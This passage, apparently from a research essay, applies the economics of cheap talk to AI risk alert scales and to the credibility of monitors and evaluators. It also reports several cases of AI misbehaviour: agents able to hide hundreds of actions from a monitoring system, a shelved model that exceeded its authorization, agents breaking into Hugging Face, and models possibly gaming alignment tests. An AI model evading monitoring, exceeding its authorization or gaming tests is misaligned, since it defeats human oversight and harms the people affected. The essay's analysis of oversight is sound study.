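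Much of the evidence is public, so outsiders can check most of what a monitor using the scale would say, but the monitor would still have discretion in borderline cases. If the six levels were equally wide and the evidence left only Levels 3 and 4 possible, a third of the scale would still be in doubt. In the uniform model, the choice between two levels is credible if the monitor's bias is below a quarter of the range in doubt, which here is about 8 points out of 100. With six levels and no public evidence, the limit is 1.7 points. The scale could therefore remain credible under moderate suspicion of bias, provided the incidents stay public.

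Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority, and they want to change the minds of policymakers who regard it as science fiction. A sceptic would therefore expect any bias to be towards alarm. Three of the six levels cover situations with little or no harm, which is consistent with such a bias but equally consistent with the ordinary purpose of a warning system, which is to detect trouble early.

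It is also hard to establish that a lack of responses makes the scale coarse. The levels are meant to set clear thresholds for an escalated response, but the paper's table lists only criteria, and practical measures are left to later publications. A ministry adopting the scale would have to decide for itself what to do at Level 3. That decision matters more than the wording of Level 5, because the paper warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and people may have too little time to intervene.

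The most likely explanation for the six levels is that the designers copied a familiar format. We can't tell from the proposal whether an audience would believe finer distinctions, because nobody has yet announced a level or reacted to one.

### Three outcomes for an AI incident

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a scale that sorts single incidents into international escalation, an alert or no international action. An alert calls for countries to share information or offer support, while escalation requires them to coordinate. Each level therefore has its own response, as one would expect if a designer had chosen three levels because the audience could respond in only three ways.

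To classify an incident, an official would first ask whether AI helped to cause it and whether its subject is within the scheme's scope. Help with making weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of the developer's control leads straight to escalation, even before anyone is harmed. For other incidents, the official considers whether several cases share a root cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders or is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

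Severity has five levels of its own, but the designers mainly use it to answer one yes-or-no question: whether an incident has reached Level 4, where the response changes. An official who needed more detail could still look up the original score.

Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten real and constructed incidents. Five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. A state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign went straight to escalation, while an alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no international action. A case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent produced only an alert, although losing control of a system is grounds for immediate escalation. The response therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as losing control.

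The test also revealed harm that could easily be missed under the scheme. At its peak, one AI system was generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. A single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, and the case led to escalation only because the researchers assessed the images together. Psychological harm from chatbots raised the same difficulty. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

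Bias could enter through that figure, because only the developer can count such users and it decides which conversations qualify. Officials could apply all eight criteria honestly and still miss a serious problem if a company with an interest in reassuring people supplied incomplete data. People would then have reason to doubt the data going into the scheme, and adding a fourth outcome wouldn't fix that.

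Gomez and colleagues want officials to track continuing harms against an agreed tolerance and act when the rate changes abnormally, as banks already do with fraud losses. Their proposal keeps a single trigger, so the final announcement can be coarse, but the underlying reports must supply a steady stream of exact figures.

A coarse threshold can spread from law into research. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors at Harvard used the same numbers to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident because frontier AI laws already used them. A shared threshold helps people coordinate, even though harm to 49 people is hardly less serious than harm to 51.

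### Official assessments without official levels

A government body might seem the most natural choice to issue an AI alert. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that the centre uses all available sources to produce assessments "which separate the bluster from the realities". UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that it draws on Britain's AI Security Institute, National Crime Agency and National Cyber Security Centre, and is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats.

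None of the published accounts of the announcement mentions a public threat level for AI. MI5 publishes one for terrorism, and the page for its *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) carries the notice "Current Threat Level: SUBSTANTIAL". For AI, McCallum gave a ranking in words. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said he would give the greatest weight to AI's potential to change the threat from biological weapons, though this misuse had not yet happened.

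The centre's main audience is the government, which will decide how to respond. Their interests are probably close, so the theory would allow fairly detailed private reports. The public, however, might suspect a security service of exaggerating threats to protect its budget or avoid blame. McCallum seemed to anticipate this when he said, as quoted in Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation". But an alarmist could say the same, so the remark can't rule out exaggeration.

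The lack of a public scale has simpler explanations. The centre is new, most of its sources are secret, and the public can do little in response to an AI threat level. McCallum also wants the centre to prevent government bodies from issuing conflicting assessments, which requires an agreed message but not necessarily a numbered scale.

A more recent official warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), also gives no risk level in its publicly quoted passages. De Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's two directors, believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global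 action*.

The institute was much more exact about what it could measure than about the risk of losing control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time was under five months. The directors described the risk of losing control with the word "could", which is compatible with almost any probability.

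We would expect this contrast if others can check the monitor's measurements but not its overall judgement, and equally if the monitor knows the growth rate of cyber abilities much better than the chance of disaster. The directors' admission of uncertainty makes the second explanation more plausible, although a monitor could also admit uncertainty to avoid committing itself.

Their warning had an effect without a numbered level. Burnham called for an agreement on AI among the G20 countries in 2027 and said the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reported that the British government had also promised in October to examine how to identify and report near misses. Neither announcement, as reported, included a public alert scale.

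### Google's stages of autonomous attack

The newest scale, published by Google's threat intelligence group in an update on 16 November 2026, tracks how far attackers have automated their work with language models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) calls it an "LLM maturity timeline". Google's analysts put the threat at Stage 5, where AI models carry out several phases of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, *Google*, The Hill, 2026).

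Google's most striking finding seemed to go beyond that definition. Its analysts found a server with a system called exploit_agent, which compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement. The finding can still be consistent with Stage 5, because a person may set up a system that then works alone. But readers who knew only the stage would miss this detail, while the headline alone might lead them to think that people no longer took part in the attacks at all.

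Outsiders can check part of the evidence, but they can't easily check what Google saw on the attackers' server. The FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX, one of the attack tools, three days before Google's report. Google counted 22 attacks in August on flaws that had no fix yet, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Other security firms can check that count against their own.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) also promotes a Google product, AI Threat Defense, so Google has an obvious interest in raising alarm. A customer might therefore discount the announced stage but still believe that attackers are moving faster. The stages seem to follow technical milestones, which an honest designer would also choose. The stage describes the most advanced attacks seen so far, so it will rarely go down, and a high stage is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

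### An exact figure from an interested party

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index looks like a counterexample to the theory. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic has a large stake in how readers react to the index, yet it published a two-digit figure rather than a broad term such as "substantial".

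The theory allows exact figures in print, so the test is whether readers would have responded differently to 22 or 30 per cent. A Reuters headline that month read that Claude "now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models". A quarter is close enough for most purposes, and few readers face a decision that depends on the remaining percentage point.

Even very suspicious readers would learn that the share was rising fast. Suppose they treated the index as pure cheap talk, thought every share equally likely beforehand and believed that Anthropic wanted them to respond as if the share were 4 points higher. The model then allows four levels, divided at 1, 18 and 51 per cent. An announcement in the bottom level in February and one in the third level in August would still show a large increase. But readers would learn from the August announcement only that the share was between 18 and 51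 per cent.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may have given Claude too much credit. The low February figure limits one form of this error. If the models had wrongly credited Claude with a fixed share of all work, that share must have been under 1 per cent, or the February figure would have been higher. This assumes Anthropic used the same method in both months. Newer models might also give Claude more credit for the same work, or researchers might have started describing their work differently, and either change could make the increase look larger than it was.

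METR's October estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 is a partial check from outside. To compare it with the index, suppose that Claude's share of the work, s, took no time at all and the rest took as long as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

With s = 0.26 the factor is 1.35, which is just inside METR's range. But any share from 23 to 67 per cent would give a factor in that range, so the match doesn't confirm the exact figure. The comparison is also very crude, because Claude may speed up work that people lead, people still spend time supervising what Claude leads, and Anthropic may have progressed faster for other reasons, such as more computing power.

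A better check would be for outsiders to re-rate a random sample of the work. With 400 pieces, their estimate would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the share they would get by rating everything, so they could tell 26 per cent from 35 but not from 28. They would also have to agree with Anthropic on what counts as one piece of work and when Claude is leading it. A small change in either definition could move the result by more than the sampling error.

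Anthropic's several audiences may also restrain it. A high figure could impress investors, and it supports the case for slowing AI development that Amodei made in the same month, but it could also bring stricter regulation. These opposing interests make the direction of any bias uncertain, which can leave more room for informative announcements, as in the earlier example of a monitor with a large bias of unknown direction. Investors could also sue over a misleading figure now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

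The index doesn't refute the theory, because the figure isn't pure cheap talk and readers probably don't use all its precision. Later figures would make a better test. If forecasters and officials reacted about twice as strongly to a rise of 10 points as to a rise of 5, they would be learning more from the figures than the broad category "rising fast".

### Verdicts

The company thresholds mostly count as chosen, because each one triggers a known set of safeguards. The verdicts on alerts are less certain, because the binding-rule test requires a real offer and the last test requires an audience that has reacted to several announcements. Neither the Institute for Security and Technology's scale nor the three-outcome scheme has a record of such reactions.

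| Scale | Verdict on its coarseness | Confidence | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Chosen, because OpenAI has few separate responses | High | How close models rated below a threshold came to it |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Chosen, though interest may affect judgements near a line | Fairly high | Results of the most dangerous tests |
| Anthropic's words for misalignment risk | Possibly forced, but rough measurement explains it equally well | Low | A numerical range, and whether readers with different interests get more detail |
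| Institute for Security and Technology's Levels 0 to 5 | Chosen, probably to match familiar alert scales | Medium | An announced level, and the response planned for each one |
| Three outcomes for AI incidents | Chosen, because each outcome has its own response | High for the design, low for how it would work in use | Who would apply it, and whether companies would supply the data |
| MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre | No public scale to judge | – | Whether its confidential assessments use levels |
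| AI Security Institute's letter | Verbal, probably because of real uncertainty | Low | Whether ministers receive probabilities in private |
| Google's stages | Chosen, to mark technical milestones | Low | How customers react to a change of stage |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Exact in print, but most readers probably learn "about a quarter and rising fast" | Medium | The underlying ratings, and reactions to later figures |

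## How one monitor can be believed about finer differences

To convey finer differences, a suspected monitor has to change one of the conditions that make its statements cheap talk, because new labels won't make it more believable. It can let outsiders check its evidence, accept a penalty for false figures, or give up something valuable when it issues a warning. It can also compare risks with one another instead of rating each one, which can work even if nobody can check the comparison. A monitor can use any of these four options without committing to an announcement rule in advance or having a second monitor beside it.

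### Evidence that outsiders can check

Suppose a developer knows exactly how dangerous its new system is, on the usual scale from 0 to 100, and always wants the weakest possible response from the government. It can prove the figure or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. If every such developer stayed silent, the government would respond as if the figure were 50. Every developer below 50 would then publish its figure to get a weaker response. Only developers between 50 and 100 would still be silent, so the government would respond to silence as if the figure were 75. Developers between 50 and 75 would then publish too, which would raise the response to silence to 87.5, and so on. In the end, the government learns every figure, because only a developer at 100 has nothing to gain by publishing.

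Economists call this *unravelling*, which goes back to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. As Wu (2022) explains in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, a seller who wants a buyer to think highly of a product has to reveal its quality, because a rational buyer would otherwise assume the worst. The worst case is whatever the speaker would least like the audience to believe. A rational audience therefore infers great danger from a reassuring developer's silence, but little danger from the silence of a monitor that leans towards alarm.

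The argument also works for a monitor that wants a response only 4 points stronger than the government wants. If the response to silence were 50, a monitor with evidence of 60 would publish it to raise the response, and one with evidence of 30 would publish it to lower the response. Only monitors with evidence between 42 and 50 would stay silent. The government would then lower its response to silence to 46, and the silent range would keep moving down until the government treated silence as evidence of 0. With cheap talk, the same bias limits the monitor to four levels.

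Evidence often proves only part of what the speaker knows. In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant may be a financial analyst, an accountant or unskilled. A degree proves that the applicant has a skill but not which one, and every applicant would prefer the finance job. Wu shows that when a speaker's wishes don't depend on the truth, evidence sorts the possibilities into groups, and within each group the speaker can offer only cheap talk. A developer would be in a similar position if it could prove that a system had passed a test for dangerous capabilities but couldn't safely publish how well it had done.

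Unravelling stalls when the audience doesn't know what the speaker holds. Suppose there is a chance p that the developer can't publish its figure for some innocent reason, such as a trade secret. The government's response to silence, s, must then be an average over developers that can't publish and developers that could but have figures above s:

s = [p/2 + (1 − p)(1 − s²)/2] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

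The solution is s = 1/(1 + √p). If p is 10 per cent, the government responds to silence as it would to a reported figure of 76, and every developer with a figure above 76 stays silent. Even if p is 1 per cent, developers can hide the worst 9 per cent of results. The government still learns the mild figures exactly, but it can't tell the most dangerous systems from one another or from systems whose developers had an innocent reason for saying nothing.

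*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) traces this problem to a 1985 paper by Dye and studies it with language models that exchange checkable and uncheckable statements. In one example, a model filing an insurance claim leaves out the patient's risk factors. The model that screens the claim detects the omission but wrongly treats it as a sign of severe symptoms, so its assessment is too favourable. An audience therefore needs to know both what is missing and why someone might have left it out.

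### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to bring outside evaluators into their companies. These *embedded evaluators* could help restart unravelling, because someone other than the developer would know which tests exist and what the results were. Their effect on the public depends on whether they are allowed to say that something is missing.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this before the pledge. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact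 sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. If such a summary doesn't mention a danger, readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing or OpenAI removed it.

Anthropic's terms for METR have become less restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Under the arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. METR's six embedded staff still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

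Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in that tier. An outsider should therefore infer more from METR's silence than from SecureBio's.

A review that METR published on 5 November suggests that deep access can improve on a company's own figures and give the public reason to disregard much more alarming ones. The review was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic had previously reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. With data from unreleased models, the estimate rose to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reports. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current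 speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

But Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, as McCandlish accepted in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR reported no sign of major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public therefore has to take METR's word on that question, much as it previously had to take Anthropic's.

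METR's willingness to disagree with Anthropic makes its word more believable, since an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would hardly publish criticism of it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

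Money can weaken that independence. METR accepts donations but isn't paid by the companies, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that they give it free access to their models. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab from inside while doing other significant business with it.

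Even a fully independent evaluator can check only claims that are precise enough to be proved wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make such claims about loss of control and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Good results on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass it. Unravelling can therefore work for test scores, incident counts and the speed of progress long before it works for the overall level of danger.

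### When a false figure costs something

Most speakers can lie, but they face some penalty for it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik adds this penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model. If the monitor's evidence is x and it publishes the figure r, it loses an additional k(r − x)². With k = 1, publishing a figure 10 points too high is as bad for the monitor as getting a response 10 points away from the one it wants.

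A monitor with a bias of 0.04 still exaggerates, and the government still subtracts something from its figures. But each extra point of exaggeration now costs more than the last. The exaggeration stops growing when one more point would cost the monitor as much as it would gain, which happens when

(r − x) · r′ = b/k

where r′ is the rate at which the published figure rises with the evidence. The lowest evidence has nothing below it to separate itself from, so the monitor reports it honestly as 0. Solving the equation from there tells the government how to work out the evidence from the figure:

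x = r − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kr/b))

With k = 1, a published figure of 50 means the monitor's evidence is 46, and a figure of 10 means it is about 6. The government isn't fooled, but the monitor has to keep exaggerating, because if its evidence were 46 and it honestly published 46, the government would take that to mean 42.

This works until the monitor's figures reach 100, the top of the scale. With evidence of 98, it would have to publish 102. In the equilibria Kartik considers most plausible, a monitor with evidence above about 94 publishes 100, and the government responds at 97. If the monitor leaned towards reassurance, it would group its reports at the bottom of the scale instead.

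The next table gives the results for a bias of 0.04 towards alarm and several costs of lying.

| Cost of lying (k) | Exaggeration grows to about | Monitor publishes 100 when evidence exceeds | Typical miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 points | 84 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4 points | 94 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 point | 98 | 0.1 |

With cheap talk, the typical miss for the same bias is 11.5 points. The monitor gains as well. With k = 1, its expected loss is about 0.003, including the penalty for its exaggerations, compared with 0.015 under cheap talk. So it should welcome a penalty for false figures, provided the audience knows about it.

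Lying costs also help when the bias is so large that, without them, the monitor could not credibly use even two different words. With a bias of 0.3 and k = 1, the government can work out the exact evidence when it is below about 60, and the monitor publishes 100 whenever it is higher. In the uniform case, published figures carry some information whenever the bias is below k + 1/4.

A moderate cost of lying can also change who should make the decision. Under cheap talk, a government facing a monitor with a bias of 0.04 would do better to let the monitor choose the response. The monitor's choice would always be 4 points too strong, but the government's own choice would typically miss by 11.5 points. Kartik finds that once k reaches 1/4, a government does better to listen and decide for itself, at least for biases below 3/16.

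If the cost is very small, every monitor publishes 100, and readers can tell one level from another only by the free remarks made alongside the figure. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a sales agent who submits a formal forecast and adds, "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual". With a bias of 0.04, readers could again distinguish only four levels from such remarks. Readers may therefore learn something from the remarks even when every report has the same top rating.

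Reports crowd together at 100 because the scale ends there. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani showed in 2007 that, without an upper limit, full revelation is possible as long as lying carries some penalty, however small. A monitor that leans towards alarm might therefore do better to publish an open-ended measure, such as METR's time horizon in hours, than a score out of 100. Its reports could still be vague if its tests stopped working at the top of the range, as METR's currently do.

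Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, and people's dislike of lying. An AI monitor could face all three. An auditor might re-score a random sample of the monitor's tests and fine it more for larger errors. If the auditor checked only one report in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect as checking every report. Falsifying a score takes more work when the monitor must also publish the transcripts and logs behind it, because they must all be consistent with the score. And if many staff worked on the assessment, each would have to go along with the lie.

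Credulous readers can also restrain a monitor from exaggerating. If one reader in five takes the published figure literally, a monitor that publishes 100 for evidence of 50 will get a far stronger response from those readers than it wants. Kartik shows that this works much like a lying cost of k = 0.25, except that the monitor's preferred figure is now the truth plus its bias.

All these penalties require someone to establish what the monitor knew when it published the figure. A court or auditor can do that for a test score, but would struggle to prove that a company believed the risk of sabotage was moderate when it announced a "very low" one. A penalty for false statements would therefore add more credibility to the measurable parts of an assessment than to its overall verdict.

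### Warnings that cost money

A monitor can also make a warning more believable by giving up something valuable. Economists call this *burning money* when the sacrifice benefits nobody and hurts the monitor equally whatever its evidence. The sacrifice can still reveal the evidence, because a monitor with stronger evidence wants a stronger response and is willing to give up more to get it.

Austen-Smith and Banks added burned money to Crawford and Sobel's model in 2000. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main theorem but proved a similar result. Given any partition from the cheap-talk model, the monitor can leave the lower levels unchanged and reveal its exact evidence within the top level through the amount it burns. If the partition is babbling, where one level covers the whole scale, the monitor can reveal all its evidence exactly, provided that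 it has enough to burn.

For a bias of 0.04, the top level starts at 0.51. In the uniform case, Kartik's formula says that a monitor with evidence x above that line must burn

0.040 + 0.08(x − 0.51)

measured in the same units as its squared losses. The first part is the price of entering the top range at all, and it hurts the monitor as much as a response that is 20 points off. It stops monitors with evidence just below 0.51 from claiming more. The second part adds 0.0008 for each further point of evidence. For a monitor that tells the truth, this exactly cancels the benefit of exaggerating slightly.

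This adds detail at the end of the scale where cheap talk from an alarmist is least precise. The typical miss falls from 11.5 points to 5.8. But the monitor's expected loss more than doubles, from 0.015 to 0.034, so it would prefer an audience that didn't expect sacrifices. Kartik shows that as the most the monitor can sacrifice shrinks towards zero, it can reveal its exact evidence only near the bottom of the scale and can convey only broad levels elsewhere.

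OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra might look like burned money. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped plans to release the model publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI presumably gave up revenue, and the public learned more from the decision than it would have from another statement about safety.

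Another explanation is that OpenAI judged the release to be a bad idea. A model that exceeds its instructions can harm customers and lead to lawsuits, so keeping it back may have cost OpenAI less than releasing it. The decision would then still show that the company thought the problem serious enough to outweigh the lost revenue. But OpenAI would have made the same decision if nobody had been watching, and the public couldn't infer the size of the danger from the lost sales.

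OpenAI may also have made the decision with regulators in mind. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Holding back one model may have been a small sacrifice to avoid stricter rules. A sceptic could add that a product too dangerous to release sounds impressive to investors. If either explanation is right, OpenAI got something in return, so its net sacrifice was smaller than the lost revenue.

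The theory of burned money also applies only to a monitor that people suspect of alarmism, which has to burn money to be believed when it reports great danger. People who suspect OpenAI of playing danger down would already believe a plain warning from it, so the company would have had no need to burn money to convince them. And if it had wanted to send a costly signal, it would probably have publicized the decision itself, but Reuters attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal.

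The simplest reading is therefore that OpenAI had found a serious fault in one model. Outsiders could learn more from what OpenAI and its competitors do next. If OpenAI releases the model after a small fix, or competitors release similar models without trouble, the fault was probably specific and the sacrifice modest. If OpenAI keeps withholding the model while losing customers to competitors, it is more likely to have seen evidence of a deeper problem.

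### Ranking risks instead of rating them

A monitor that would exaggerate every risk may still be able to rank them honestly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed this in *Comparative Cheap Talk* (2007), with the example of a professor who wants to praise all her students to an employer. The employer can't believe her when she calls every student excellent, but can believe her ranking, because ranking one student higher means ranking another lower.

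Suppose a monitor has separate evidence on cyber risk, c, and biological risk, d. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the two are independent. The monitor wants the response to each risk to be stronger by b than the government would choose, and it can say only "cyber is worse" or "biology is worse". The larger of two such values averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, so the government responds at 67 to the risk the monitor names and at 33 to the other.

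With squared losses, the monitor's loss from naming biology minus its loss from naming cyber is

(2/3)[(c + b) − (d + b)] = (2/3)(c − d)

The bias cancels out when the monitor ranks the two risks, so it does better by naming whichever is really worse. For example, with a bias of 0.3 and evidence of 60 on cyber and 40 on biology, the monitor wants responses of 90 and 70. A truthful ranking gets it 67 and 33, which are both too low. A false ranking gets it 33 and 67, which is worse because the response on cyber falls so far short. The same monitor could not credibly use even two levels to rate either risk alone.

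One comparison conveys only a little. It reduces the typical miss for each risk from 28.9 points to 23.6. A longer ranking conveys more. With n unrelated risks, the residual error for each is

1/(6(n + 1))

so the typical miss is 16.7 points for five risks and 12.3 for ten. A full ranking of ten risks by a monitor with any bias, as long as it is the same for all of them, is therefore almost as informative about each risk as a four-level scale from a monitor with a bias of 0.04. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved more generally that a ranking can come close to revealing everything as the number of items grows.

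The ranking becomes distorted if the monitor leans more strongly towards one of the risks. Suppose it wants a response 5 points stronger on cyber but 25 points stronger on biology, perhaps because its founders came from biosecurity. If the government responded as before, the monitor would name biology even when cyber was worse by up to 20 points. The government would then treat "biology is worse" as weaker evidence about biology and "cyber is worse" as stronger evidence about cyber. In borderline cases, naming cyber would now bring too strong a response on cyber, so the monitor would name it only when cyber was worse by even more than 20 points.

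In equilibrium, the monitor names cyber only if cyber is worse by at least 47 points, which happens in 14 per cent of cases. The government then responds at 82 to cyber and 18 to biology. When the monitor names biology, as it usually does, the government responds at 45 to cyber and 55 to biology, close to what it would have done without an announcement. The typical miss is 25.7 points. If the two leans differed by 50 points or more, the monitor would always name biology and the comparison would carry no information.

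Equal biases on the two risks aren't enough to make a comparison believable if the monitor cares much more about getting the response to one of them right. In the extreme case, it doesn't care how the government responds to cyber. Its choice of words then depends only on the evidence about biology, so the apparent comparison becomes a two-word scale for one risk, which nobody could believe with a bias of 0.3.

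Before trusting a ranking, an audience should therefore ask whether the monitor gains more from fear of one risk than from fear of another. The head of MI5 gave the most weight to AI's effect on biological weapons. There would be good reason to dismiss that ranking if MI5 seemed to gain more from fear of biological weapons than from fear of cyberattacks, but a general suspicion that security services exaggerate is not enough. A company that sells cyber defences is less believable if it ranks cyber risks first, but it would be unusually believable if it ranked biological risks first.

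The two risks don't have to look equally serious beforehand. If everyone already expects cyber to be worse, saying so tells them little, but the monitor can instead say which risk exceeds expectations by more. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that some credible comparison always exists when what the monitor wants doesn't depend on its evidence, even if the risks differ in size.

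Rankings are least useful when all the risks rise together. If the next generation of models makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control all more dangerous by the same amount, their order stays the same, so the monitor can't report the change by ranking them. Adding a familiar danger such as influenza to the list wouldn't solve this. The public already knows roughly how dangerous influenza is, so "worse than influenza" is in effect a rating of the AI risk, and a monitor that leans towards alarm would say it too soon.

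## What second monitors, intermediaries and pre-agreed responses add

A government that can't check a monitor's evidence can still consult a second monitor, put a neutral intermediary between itself and the monitor, or promise in advance how it will respond. Economists have studied all three assuming squared losses and, in most cases, evidence that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so we can compare the gains directly.

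### Two monitors that see the same evidence

Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, and the second hears what the first said. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

Suppose a safety non-profit wants a response 8 points stronger than the government does, and a developer wants one 8 points weaker. If the government heard only from the non-profit, the non-profit could credibly report three levels of risk, and the typical miss would be 16.2 points. With both reporting, the government can ask the non-profit only whether the risk is low and the developer only whether it is high, because each is believable when its answer goes against its own bias.

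Let the low level be w wide. The non-profit's lean makes the middle level wider than the low one by 4 × 0.08, or 0.32. The developer's lean makes the high level narrower than the middle one by the same amount. The three widths fill the scale when

w + (w + 0.32) + w = 1

so w is about 0.23. The lines fall at 23 and 77, the government responds at 11, 50 or 89, and the typical miss drops to 12.5 points.

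Two alarmists can't divide the work like this, because neither is believable when it reports high risk. But how much they can reveal together depends heavily on whether one hears the other's report before sending its own. Suppose two non-profits, each with a bias of 8 points, send the government sealed figures, and the government follows the lower one. Neither gains by exaggerating alone, because the government would follow the other's lower figure. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that two senders biased in the same direction can reveal everything this way, however large their biases.

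The rule fails if the second non-profit hears the first one's announcement before making its own. With evidence of 40, the first announces 48, the second repeats it, and both get exactly the response they want. The rule would also fail if they agreed on a number by phone before sealing their envelopes. Safety organizations usually speak in public and know each other well, so Krishna and Morgan's pessimistic result probably fits them better than the sealed-envelope result.

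The government can also learn the exact truth from opponents' sealed figures, as long as the opponents' two biases add up to no more than half the scale. But it must then answer even small disagreements with a response far from both figures. Suppose the non-profit reports 42 and the developer 40. If the truth is 40, the non-profit has exaggerated, and it gains from any response between 40 and 56. If the truth is 42, the developer has understated, and it gains from any response between 26 and 42. To keep both honest, the government must respond at 26 or below, or at 56 or above.

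Honest measurement errors could easily produce a two-point gap, so no sensible government would follow this rule. The low-or-high questions avoid this problem because the answers contradict each other only if the non-profit says "low" and the developer says "high", which would take errors of more than 50 points.

With three or more monitors, the government can ignore a lone dissenter. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that the monitors then all report truthfully if they observe the same facts and misreporting leaves them worse off. Real evaluators seldom produce identical figures, but a government could follow the median of three. A single exaggerator could then push the response no further than the more alarming of the other two figures would.

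### Two monitors and several risks

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) found that two experts can almost always reveal everything about a problem with several dimensions, even if their biases are very large. The method is to ask each expert a question whose answer can't move the response in the direction that expert wants.

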